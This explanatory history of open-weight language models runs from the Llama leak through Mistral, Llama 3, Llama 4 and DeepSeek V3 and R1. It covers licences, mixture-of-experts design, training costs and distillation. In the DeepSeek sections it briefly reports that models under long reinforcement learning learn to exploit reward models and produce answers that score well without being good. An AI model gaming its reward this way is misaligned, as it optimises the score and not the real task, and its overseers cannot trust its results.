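Running the model became cheaper too. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs Llama on an ordinary laptop without a graphics card. It uses quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Llama's weights came as 16-bit numbers. llama.cpp rounds each one to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits, and stores a shared scale for every small group of weights. This shrinks Llama 7B from over 13 gigabytes to about 4, with a small loss of quality. Other programmers soon ran it on a phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer that costs less than $100.

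### "We have no moat"

In early May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer under the title "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". A moat, in business, is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. The memo gave one employee's opinion rather than company policy. Its author argued that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while volunteers overtook both:

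- In a few weeks, volunteers had solved problems that Google still considered open, such as running a language model on a phone.
- Low-rank fine-tuning had cut the cost of an experiment to about $100 and a day's work, so thousands of people could try ideas. Their improvements could be added to one another, whereas a company that retrained a giant model from scratch lost the earlier ones.
- Small, carefully chosen datasets were making up for the volunteers' lack of data.
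- Customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one were about as good.
- Secrecy could not protect a lead for long, since researchers regularly moved between companies.

The author concluded that Google should publish the weights of its own small models and try to lead the outside effort. The author thought Meta had gained most from the leak because many people were now improving a model built on Meta's architecture, and Meta could use their work in its own products.

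The memo's argument depended on how good the free models had become, and its evidence for that was Vicuna's chart of scores assigned by GPT-4. If Vicuna's score of 92 percent meant that it was nearly as capable as ChatGPT, a $300 fine-tuning run had removed most of OpenAI's advantage.

### Testing the imitations

Three weeks later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's old GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the two smaller Llamas on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the text was a broad mixture of about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They also had ChatGPT write a narrow set of 6,000 short factual questions with answers,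 in the style of a test called Natural Questions.

Human judges liked the results. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and they rated around 70 percent of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests with fixed answers, the broad imitations did no better than the base models they came from. This held for MMLU, for programming problems and for Natural Questions, where some scores fell:

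| Model | Base model | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| Llama 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the same questions. The narrow training closed about a third of the smaller model's gap to ChatGPT and nearly two-thirds of the larger model's. Copying one skill was therefore practical if the imitator collected examples of it.

The crowd workers saw something different because the imitation models copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base Llama also used one 13 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the imitation trained on the most data and 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT. The imitation also used an authoritative tone in 98 percent of its answers, the same share as ChatGPT. In one example, it explained a machine-learning technique in a tidy list of differences with a summary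 at the end. Nearly everything it said was wrong, but a reader who did not know the subject could easily have preferred its answer.

GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers' and were slightly more favourable to ChatGPT. This weakens the 90 percent claim for Vicuna, which was trained on the same kind of data and also rated by GPT-4.

More imitation data did little to improve the human ratings or test scores, but a larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Their largest imitation set was less than a six-thousandth the size of the text Meta had used to pre-train Llama 13B. To match ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks, an imitator would need either a far larger and more varied collection of answers or a better base model.

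The experiment was limited to models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the team used size as a stand-in for the quality of a base model. The team trained models only to copy finished answers, although a stronger model can also grade a weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning. Later distillation achieved more with better data, as DeepSeek showed in 2025 by training small models on long worked solutions.

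### What survived of the memo

The memo was right about post-training for ordinary conversation. If a company's only advantage was that its model followed instructions politely, a rival with an equally good base model could copy that behavior for a few hundred dollars. Gudibande and colleagues reached the same conclusion and warned that businesses relying on off-the-shelf models and private fine-tuning data were especially vulnerable to imitation. The imitation models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text than their base models.

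The memo wrongly treated this as OpenAI's whole advantage. The volunteers had made Llama easier to use and cheaper to run, but making it much more knowledgeable or better at reasoning would have required a better base model.

### GPT-4's lead after the leak

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eleven days after the torrent appeared. It disclosed neither the model's size nor its training method. Epoch AI has since scored GPT-4 and the main open-weight models of those months on its capabilities index, and estimated the computation behind each:

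| Model | Developer | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Llama 65B | Meta | 5.5 × 10²³ | 109.3 |
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 2.4 × 10²³ | 103.5 |
| Llama 13B | Meta | 7.8 × 10²² | 99.6 |
| Llama 7B | Meta | 4.0 × 10²² | 95.6 |
| MPT-7B | MosaicML, US | 4.2 × 10²² | 93.4 |

GPT-4 scored almost 17 points higher than Llama 65B, about twice the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores are far apart. The index has no score for Vicuna, but the imitation study gives little reason to expect that it would score far above Llama 13B. By the end of June, no open-weight model in Epoch's table had passed Llama 65B, so the gap was the same as when GPT-4 came out.

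People far from the frontier gained much more. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, one of the best models they could previously have used without restrictions, scores 33.6 on MMLU, compared with 63.4 for Llama 65B. But the leak did not change Meta's licence, so a company that built a product on the files risked a lawsuit. Some developers trained their own models instead. MosaicML, a start-up, released MPT-7B for commercial use in May, after a training run that took about as much computation as Llama 7B's, and it scored within about two points of Llama 7B. For a model of that size, a developer with published methods and a moderate budget could replace the leaked weights in ten weeks. GPT-4 had taken about 38 times as much computation as the largest Llama, and nobody had leaked or published anything that would let a rival avoid using that much.

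## July 2023 to 2024: Llama and Mistral released on purpose

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the first Llama leaked. Almost anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and build a commercial product on them. The released models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had not had enough time to probe it for harmful behaviour.

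On exam questions and school mathematics, the largest Llama 2 was about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. It was much worse at programming, and GPT-4 was far ahead of both models.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

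A company with no large model of its own could now offer a chatbot close to GPT-3.5 without paying OpenAI or risking a lawsuit from Meta, but there was still no free substitute for OpenAI's best model.

### What the Llama 2 licence restricted

Two terms of the licence concerned rivals. The first required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to get separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Google, Apple and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were above the limit, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, were below it. A start-up that passed 700 million users after the release kept its rights. The limit therefore mainly stopped the largest platforms from putting Meta's model into their products for free, and did little to stop other AI laboratories. Meta kept the limit in later versions, and *The State of the Art Is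 Open*, an article on Llama 3.1, notes that it could force Meta's largest competitors to negotiate a licence.

The other term banned using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except derivatives of Llama 2. A developer could train Llama 2 further and sell the result, but could not use its answers to train a model from a different family.

The ban also covered uses that outsiders would never see. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes how the company used Llama 2 to select training text for Llama 3. Meta gave Llama 2's chat model a description of the quality it wanted and had the model judge whether web documents met it. It then trained a small, fast classifier on these judgements to select the text. The licence forbade competitors from filtering their own pre-training text this way, but Meta would have had trouble proving a breach,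 since few developers publish their training text or the tools that select it.

### Mistral 7B

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2023 by former researchers from Meta and DeepMind, released its first model on 27 September that year. It chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit the number of users or ban training other models on the outputs. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported that the model beat Llama 2 13B on every benchmark they ran, although it was about half the size. On reasoning, comprehension and science questions, it performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size. On factual knowledge, it matched a Llama 2 model only 1.9 times its size, probably because a small model has less room to store facts.

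Mistral described the model's architecture but disclosed neither the training data nor the amount of computation used. The architecture differed from Llama's in a few ways. In an ordinary transformer, every token can draw on all earlier tokens, so long texts require much more computation. In each layer of Mistral 7B, a token can draw on only the previous 4,096 tokens. Information can still travel further because each layer passes on what the layer below has gathered, in theory up to about 131,000 tokens over 32 layers.

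Four of the Mistral 7B paper's 18 authors had also co-written the original Llama paper. Mistral trained its own weights, but some of its staff already knew how to train such a model. The leaked Google memo had argued in May that secrecy could not protect a lead for long because researchers change employers, and Mistral is an example.

### Mixtral and mixture-of-experts

On 11 December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, also under Apache 2.0. It was the first widely used open-weight model with a mixture-of-experts design, which stores many weights but uses only some of them for each token.

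A layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention part lets a token draw on earlier ones, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold most of the weights. Mixtral has eight of them in every layer, called experts, and processes a token as follows:

1. A small matrix called the router turns the token's vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, into eight scores, one per expert.
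2. The layer keeps the two highest scores and converts them into fractions that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become 0.73 and 0.27.
3. The two chosen experts process the vector, and the layer adds their results in those proportions:

output = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are the fractions.

The architecture that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, published makes it possible to count the saving. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million weights. Across 32 layers, that gives

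all experts: 32 × 8 × 176 million ≈ 45.1 billion

experts used for one token: 32 × 2 × 176 million ≈ 11.3 billion

Every token also uses the remaining 1.6 billion weights, most of them in the attention layers. Mixtral therefore has about 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes about 93 gigabytes.

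Jiang and colleagues found that the router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics-style manuscripts among the experts in nearly the same way, although the name "expert" suggests specialization by subject. The router seemed to respond more to grammar and formatting. In Python programs, for instance, it often sent the word "self" to the same expert.

Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B on most tests with about a fifth of the computation per token. It scored 70.6 on MMLU, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, it was rated 1,121 on 22 December. The best version of GPT-3.5 was rated 1,117, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model, was rated 1,243. Under the rating formula, the 122-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo means that voters would prefer Mixtral's answer about one time in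 three.

Mistral later restricted its strongest models. In February 2024 it offered Mistral Large only through an API. That July it published the weights of the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, but companies needed a special licence to use them commercially.

### Llama 3.1 405B nearly reaches the frontier

Meta released Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 18 April 2024. It released a 405-billion-parameter model on 23 July as part of Llama 3.1, along with a letter in which Zuckerberg argued for open releases. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and each model's distance from the highest-scoring closed model available when it came out. It also includes Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025.

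| Model | Release | Parameters | Training operations | Licence | ECI | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 8.1 × 10²³ | Llama 2 | 113.1 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | not disclosed | Apache 2.0 | 111.4 | 15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 7.7 × 10²³ | Apache 2.0 | 117.7 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3 | 122.7 | 5 |
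| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 | 129.1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Llama 4 | 133.1 | 12 |

The index has no score for the first GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, so Mixtral was probably more than eight points behind. Epoch AI marks its estimate of Mixtral's computation as speculative.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in July 2024, was a month old and scored 130.0. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, the model ranked second of the 67 that Epoch tracked at the time. Meta's own tests gave a similar result, although the gap was larger on some of the harder ones:

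| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with reasoning written out | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

No Western open-weight model had come this close to the frontier since OpenAI closed GPT-3. The main reason was that Meta spent as much on computation as the leaders did and then gave the result away. It trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The standard estimate gives

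6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly 50 times the figure for Llama 2 70B and about 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost roughly $60 million to $90 million at rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour. Anyone who downloaded the model avoided that cost, as well as the cost of staff and failed experiments.

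*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes Llama 3's improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to larger-scale training. The architecture was much the same as in the first two generations, and Meta decided against mixture-of-experts to keep training stable.

Slow progress in closed models also helped Meta. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the best closed score in Epoch AI's table rose by only four points, from 126.0 for GPT-4 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's best score rose by 16 points in the year after Llama 2. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. These scored 136 to 137, and the full o1 reached 142.8 in December. Llama 3.1 405B fell from one point behind the frontier to 14 points behind in less than five months.

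### Meta lifts the ban on using outputs

With Llama 3.1, Meta allowed developers to use the models' outputs, including those of the 405B model, to improve other models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) confirms that Meta removed the clause that had prohibited this. Meta added a requirement that anyone who distributed a model trained on the outputs put "Llama" at the start of its name. The limit of 700 million users remained.

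The change mattered more for the 405B model than it would have for its smaller predecessors. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a standard server with eight H100s, so Meta also published a compressed version. Ordinary fine-tuning, at about 16 bytes per weight, would need more than 80 such chips for memory alone. Few companies could afford to adapt the model, but many could rent access to it and train a smaller model on its answers, as Meta had done to improve the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Companies could now legally do the same with their own base models instead of starting from Llama.

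### Who trained further from the weights

In 2024 Meta announced nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models, according to Björkegren. This figure overstates the number of users, since one company's servers may download the same files many times. It also does not distinguish people who only ran the models from those who trained them further. The following developers took different things from the releases:

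| Developer and model | What it took | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna team, Vicuna 1.5 | Llama 2 weights | Conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
| Hugging Face, Zephyr-7B | Mistral 7B weights | Conversations from ChatGPT and ratings from GPT-4 |
| Mistral, an early customer model | Llama 2 weights | Further pre-training |
| Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 weights | Post-training with published data and methods |
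| DeepSeek, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 weights | Worked solutions from its own R1 model |
| 01.AI, Yi-34B | Llama architecture | Its own pre-training |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek LLM 67B | Most of the Llama architecture | Its own pre-training |

Zephyr, from October 2023, shows how much a small team could do with someone else's base model. Hugging Face's researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by ChatGPT. They then trained it to prefer the better of two answers, using GPT-4's ratings of answers to about 64,000 prompts. The training took a few hours on 16 A100 chips. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, while Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, ten times as large, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 grades MT-Bench, and the Berkeley imitation study had already found that such ratings reward style. *Characteristic AI Agents via Large Language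 Models* (2024) describes Vicuna 1.5 as a similar fine-tune, based on Llama 2 instead of the original Llama.

Mistral's case is more informative about competition, because the company also trained its own base models. In January 2024 somebody leaked the weights of an unknown 70-billion-parameter model that performed surprisingly well. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, which the company had retrained from Llama 2 to start serving a few early customers quickly. Mistral finished this training on the day it released Mistral 7B. Using Llama 2 thus let a young company sell a large model months before it could have built one from scratch. Mensch presented the model as a stopgap, and Mistral later competed mainly by offering models it had pre-trained itself.

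### Yi-34B and DeepSeek: the same design, different weights

01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, released Yi-34B on 2 November 2023. The model soon topped a leaderboard of open models. Eric Hartford, an American developer, pointed out on Hugging Face that Yi had the same architecture as Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two components. The company admitted using Llama's design and restored the original names, but said it had trained the model from scratch.

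The published files support 01.AI. The architecture fixes the dimensions of every matrix of weights, so a developer cannot simply load one model's numbers into another of a different shape. Yi's vectors are 7,168 numbers wide. Those of the first Llama's 33-billion-parameter model are 6,656 wide, and those of Code Llama 34B, a programming model Meta had released in August, are 8,192 wide. Yi also divides text into a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama's. Its training on about 3 trillion tokens comes to

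6 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹²) = 6.1 × 10²³ operations

which is three-quarters of the computation that Meta had used for Llama 2 70B. On the ECI, Yi scores 117.4, four points higher than Llama 2 70B, with half as many parameters.

01.AI still benefited from Meta's work, because it could begin with a design known to work at this size and programs such as llama.cpp could run its model with few changes. The new names annoyed developers, who had to convert otherwise compatible files before their usual tools would accept them. 01.AI also owed users a clearer acknowledgement than it had given. Using Meta's design did not reduce the computation 01.AI needed for pre-training.

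Llama's design came largely from other people's published work. Touvron and colleagues credited outside papers for the way the model normalises numbers between steps, its feed-forward blocks and its method of encoding each token's position in a text. That method, rotary position embedding, came from researchers at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen. A developer could have assembled most of the same architecture from the papers if Meta had never released any weights, though Llama showed that the combination worked.

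DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company funded by a hedge fund, acknowledged in its January 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM that the model's detailed design largely followed Llama's. The 67-billion-parameter model had 95 layers, compared with 80 in Llama 2 70B, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text. Training took about as much computation as it did for Llama 2 70B. In May 2024, DeepSeek departed from that design with DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model with its own, more efficient attention mechanism. V2 scores 124.4 on Epoch AI's index and Llama 3 70B scores 122.7, although V2 took about an eighth as much computation to train.

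Press reports often blurred the difference between a model's design and its weights. In February 2024 the *New York Times* opened an article on China's dependence on American AI technology with the example of Yi. The article said that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained its system with new data, which readers could easily take to mean that 01.AI had started from Meta's weights. Reuters's November 2024 report did describe reuse of weights. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama to answer questions about military intelligence, using 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that the model was outdated and that the researchers had used it without permission.

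Llama's weights therefore helped 01.AI and DeepSeek much less in 2023 than they helped Chinese groups that could not pay for large training runs. The two companies would have trailed OpenAI by about as much if they had copied Llama's design from a paper. DeepSeek did use Llama's weights in January 2025, when it trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions written by R1, its reasoning model, to make a smaller version of R1 for others to run. It had already built R1 on its own base model.

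### Llama 4 loses the lead among open models

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and switched to a mixture-of-experts design. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, and both use 17 billion for each token. Meta also announced Behemoth, a model of about two trillion parameters that was still in training. It had used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick but never released it.

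Maverick scored four points higher on the ECI than Llama 3.1 405B with about a seventeenth of the training computation, not counting the computation Meta used for its teacher model. But competitors had improved faster. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, scored 145.1, which put Maverick 12 points behind the frontier, almost as far behind as Llama 2 had been. Meta also no longer had the leading open-weight model. Maverick had the same score as DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and trailed R1 by almost seven points.

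A dispute over testing made the reception worse. Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, but had earned it with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

In July 2024, developers who wanted to build on the strongest open weights had good reason to choose Llama. After April 2025, the best candidates came from China, and Meta published no larger Llama to compete with them. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out a year later as a closed model.

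## December 2024 to mid-2025: DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 was a general chat model pre-trained from scratch. R1 came from the same base model but, like OpenAI's o1, worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had kept o1's weights and training method secret, but DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so a rival could copy the approach without using the weights.

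### How V3 saved computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1 405B, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. Meta trained it on about the same amount of text, so nearly all the difference comes from the number of parameters used for each token.

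V3 is a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral, but with many small experts in each layer instead of eight large ones. In 58 of its 61 layers V3 has 256, of which the router picks eight, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Each expert holds about 44 million weights, a quarter as many as one of Mixtral's. That gives

all experts: 58 × 257 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion

experts used for one token: 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion

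Mixtral's router can choose among 28 pairs of experts in a layer, while V3's can choose among trillions of combinations, so each expert can specialise more narrowly.

A router tends to favour a few experts, which leaves others untrained and some chips idle. Earlier designs changed the training objective to penalise uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler method, in which the router adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, DeepSeek's software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their results count.

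DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention needs. While a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. In a standard design with V3's dimensions, this would take 32,768 numbers per token and layer. V3 instead stores 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values, and 64 more for the token's position. For a text of 128,000 tokens at two bytes per number, that reduces the memory from about 510 gigabytes to 9. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory in a simpler way, needs about seven times as much as V3. The reduction mainly makes V3 cheaper to run, but it also helps in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write long answers.

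DeepSeek made the training run cheaper by using low-precision arithmetic. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which the chips can multiply about twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up over a long run, and DeepSeek wrote that nobody had previously shown the method to work on such a large model.

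DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Tokens constantly have to travel between chips to reach their experts, so its engineers scheduled most of these transfers to happen while the chips were computing something else.

### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek listed the chip time for V3 and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

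| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 chips. The chip-hours it reported are plausible. Dividing the standard estimate of training operations by those hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, the same rate that Meta's reported hours imply for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek therefore did not need exceptional efficiency per chip to train V3 in the time it claimed.

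The total covers only the final run. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and is based on a rental price, although buying 2,048 such chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars. During post-training, DeepSeek used examples from an early R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 hours listed for this stage can hardly include the training of that model.

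A company that copied V3's published design would have had to pay for its own training run, but it could have skipped many of the experiments whose costs are not included in the $5.6 million.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked examples

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. The company skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers and gave V3-Base problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what happened for each problem:

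1. The model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program scored them. It compared a mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.
3. The training software compared each attempt with the rest of the group:

   advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

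4. It adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one step could change the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

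DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimisation. It uses the group's average in place of the estimate that other set-ups get from a value model. DeepSeek also avoided reward models for reasoning problems, because in long training runs a model tends to find answers that score well without being good.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and after about 8,000 training steps the model began to write "wait" often before reconsidering part of its reasoning.

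DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no demonstrations of how to do this during reinforcement learning, but it acknowledged that the pre-training text for V3-Base, the underlying model, contained many worked solutions, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. The company denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

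### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was an awkward assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in one answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It collected several thousand correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
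3. It had this model answer many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on all 800,000.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and everyday requests. Reward models judged the everyday answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit them in longer training.

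| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (everyday requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

Training on the readable examples at first made the model worse at mathematics. Most of the later work restored that ability while making the answers useful to people. The final R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME.

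### R1 against o1

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

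R1 matched o1 on mathematics and contest programming, the areas where its training included the most problems with checkable answers. It was weaker than o1 on science and code editing, and much weaker on obscure facts, which a model mostly learns in pre-training. DeepSeek used OpenAI's reported scores for o1 because it had trouble accessing OpenAI's API from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests differently. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75 percent and o1 solved 80 percent.

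### What the reasoning stage cost

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of R1 in the version of its paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours on H800 chips, producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per GPU hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. Business Today's *DeepSeek says it trained AI for just US$294,000 shaking up global tech* (2025) linked this sum to 80 hours on 512 chips, but that covers only the training of R1 itself, which would have cost about $82,000.

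Turning V3-Base into R1 therefore took about 5 percent of the chip time needed to make both. A rival that started from the published base could avoid the other 95 percent, a smaller share than in the earlier Llama 2 fine-tuning example. The $294,000 again excludes preparation, such as trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model and work on two methods that DeepSeek abandoned. The paper describes both failures, so other laboratories could learn from them.

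The method also worked only with a good base model. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Reinforcement learning was also effective on a small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pre-trained specifically for mathematics. After DeepSeek's training, it reached 22 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

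### The distilled models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to fine-tune six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and published all six. It trained them only to imitate R1's written solutions and did not use reinforcement learning on them.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
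| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| For comparison: GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest model beat GPT-4o on the AIME, though it fell far behind on science and programming. None of the six matched R1 on any of these tests.

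Copying still worked much better here than in the Berkeley imitation study. DeepSeek started with better base models and used far more text. Its examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the largest set in the Berkeley study. Most were complete solutions that DeepSeek had checked, so a student model could learn the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on this text twice takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, a two-thousandth of its pre-training compute. At V3's efficiency, that would cost less than $3,000.

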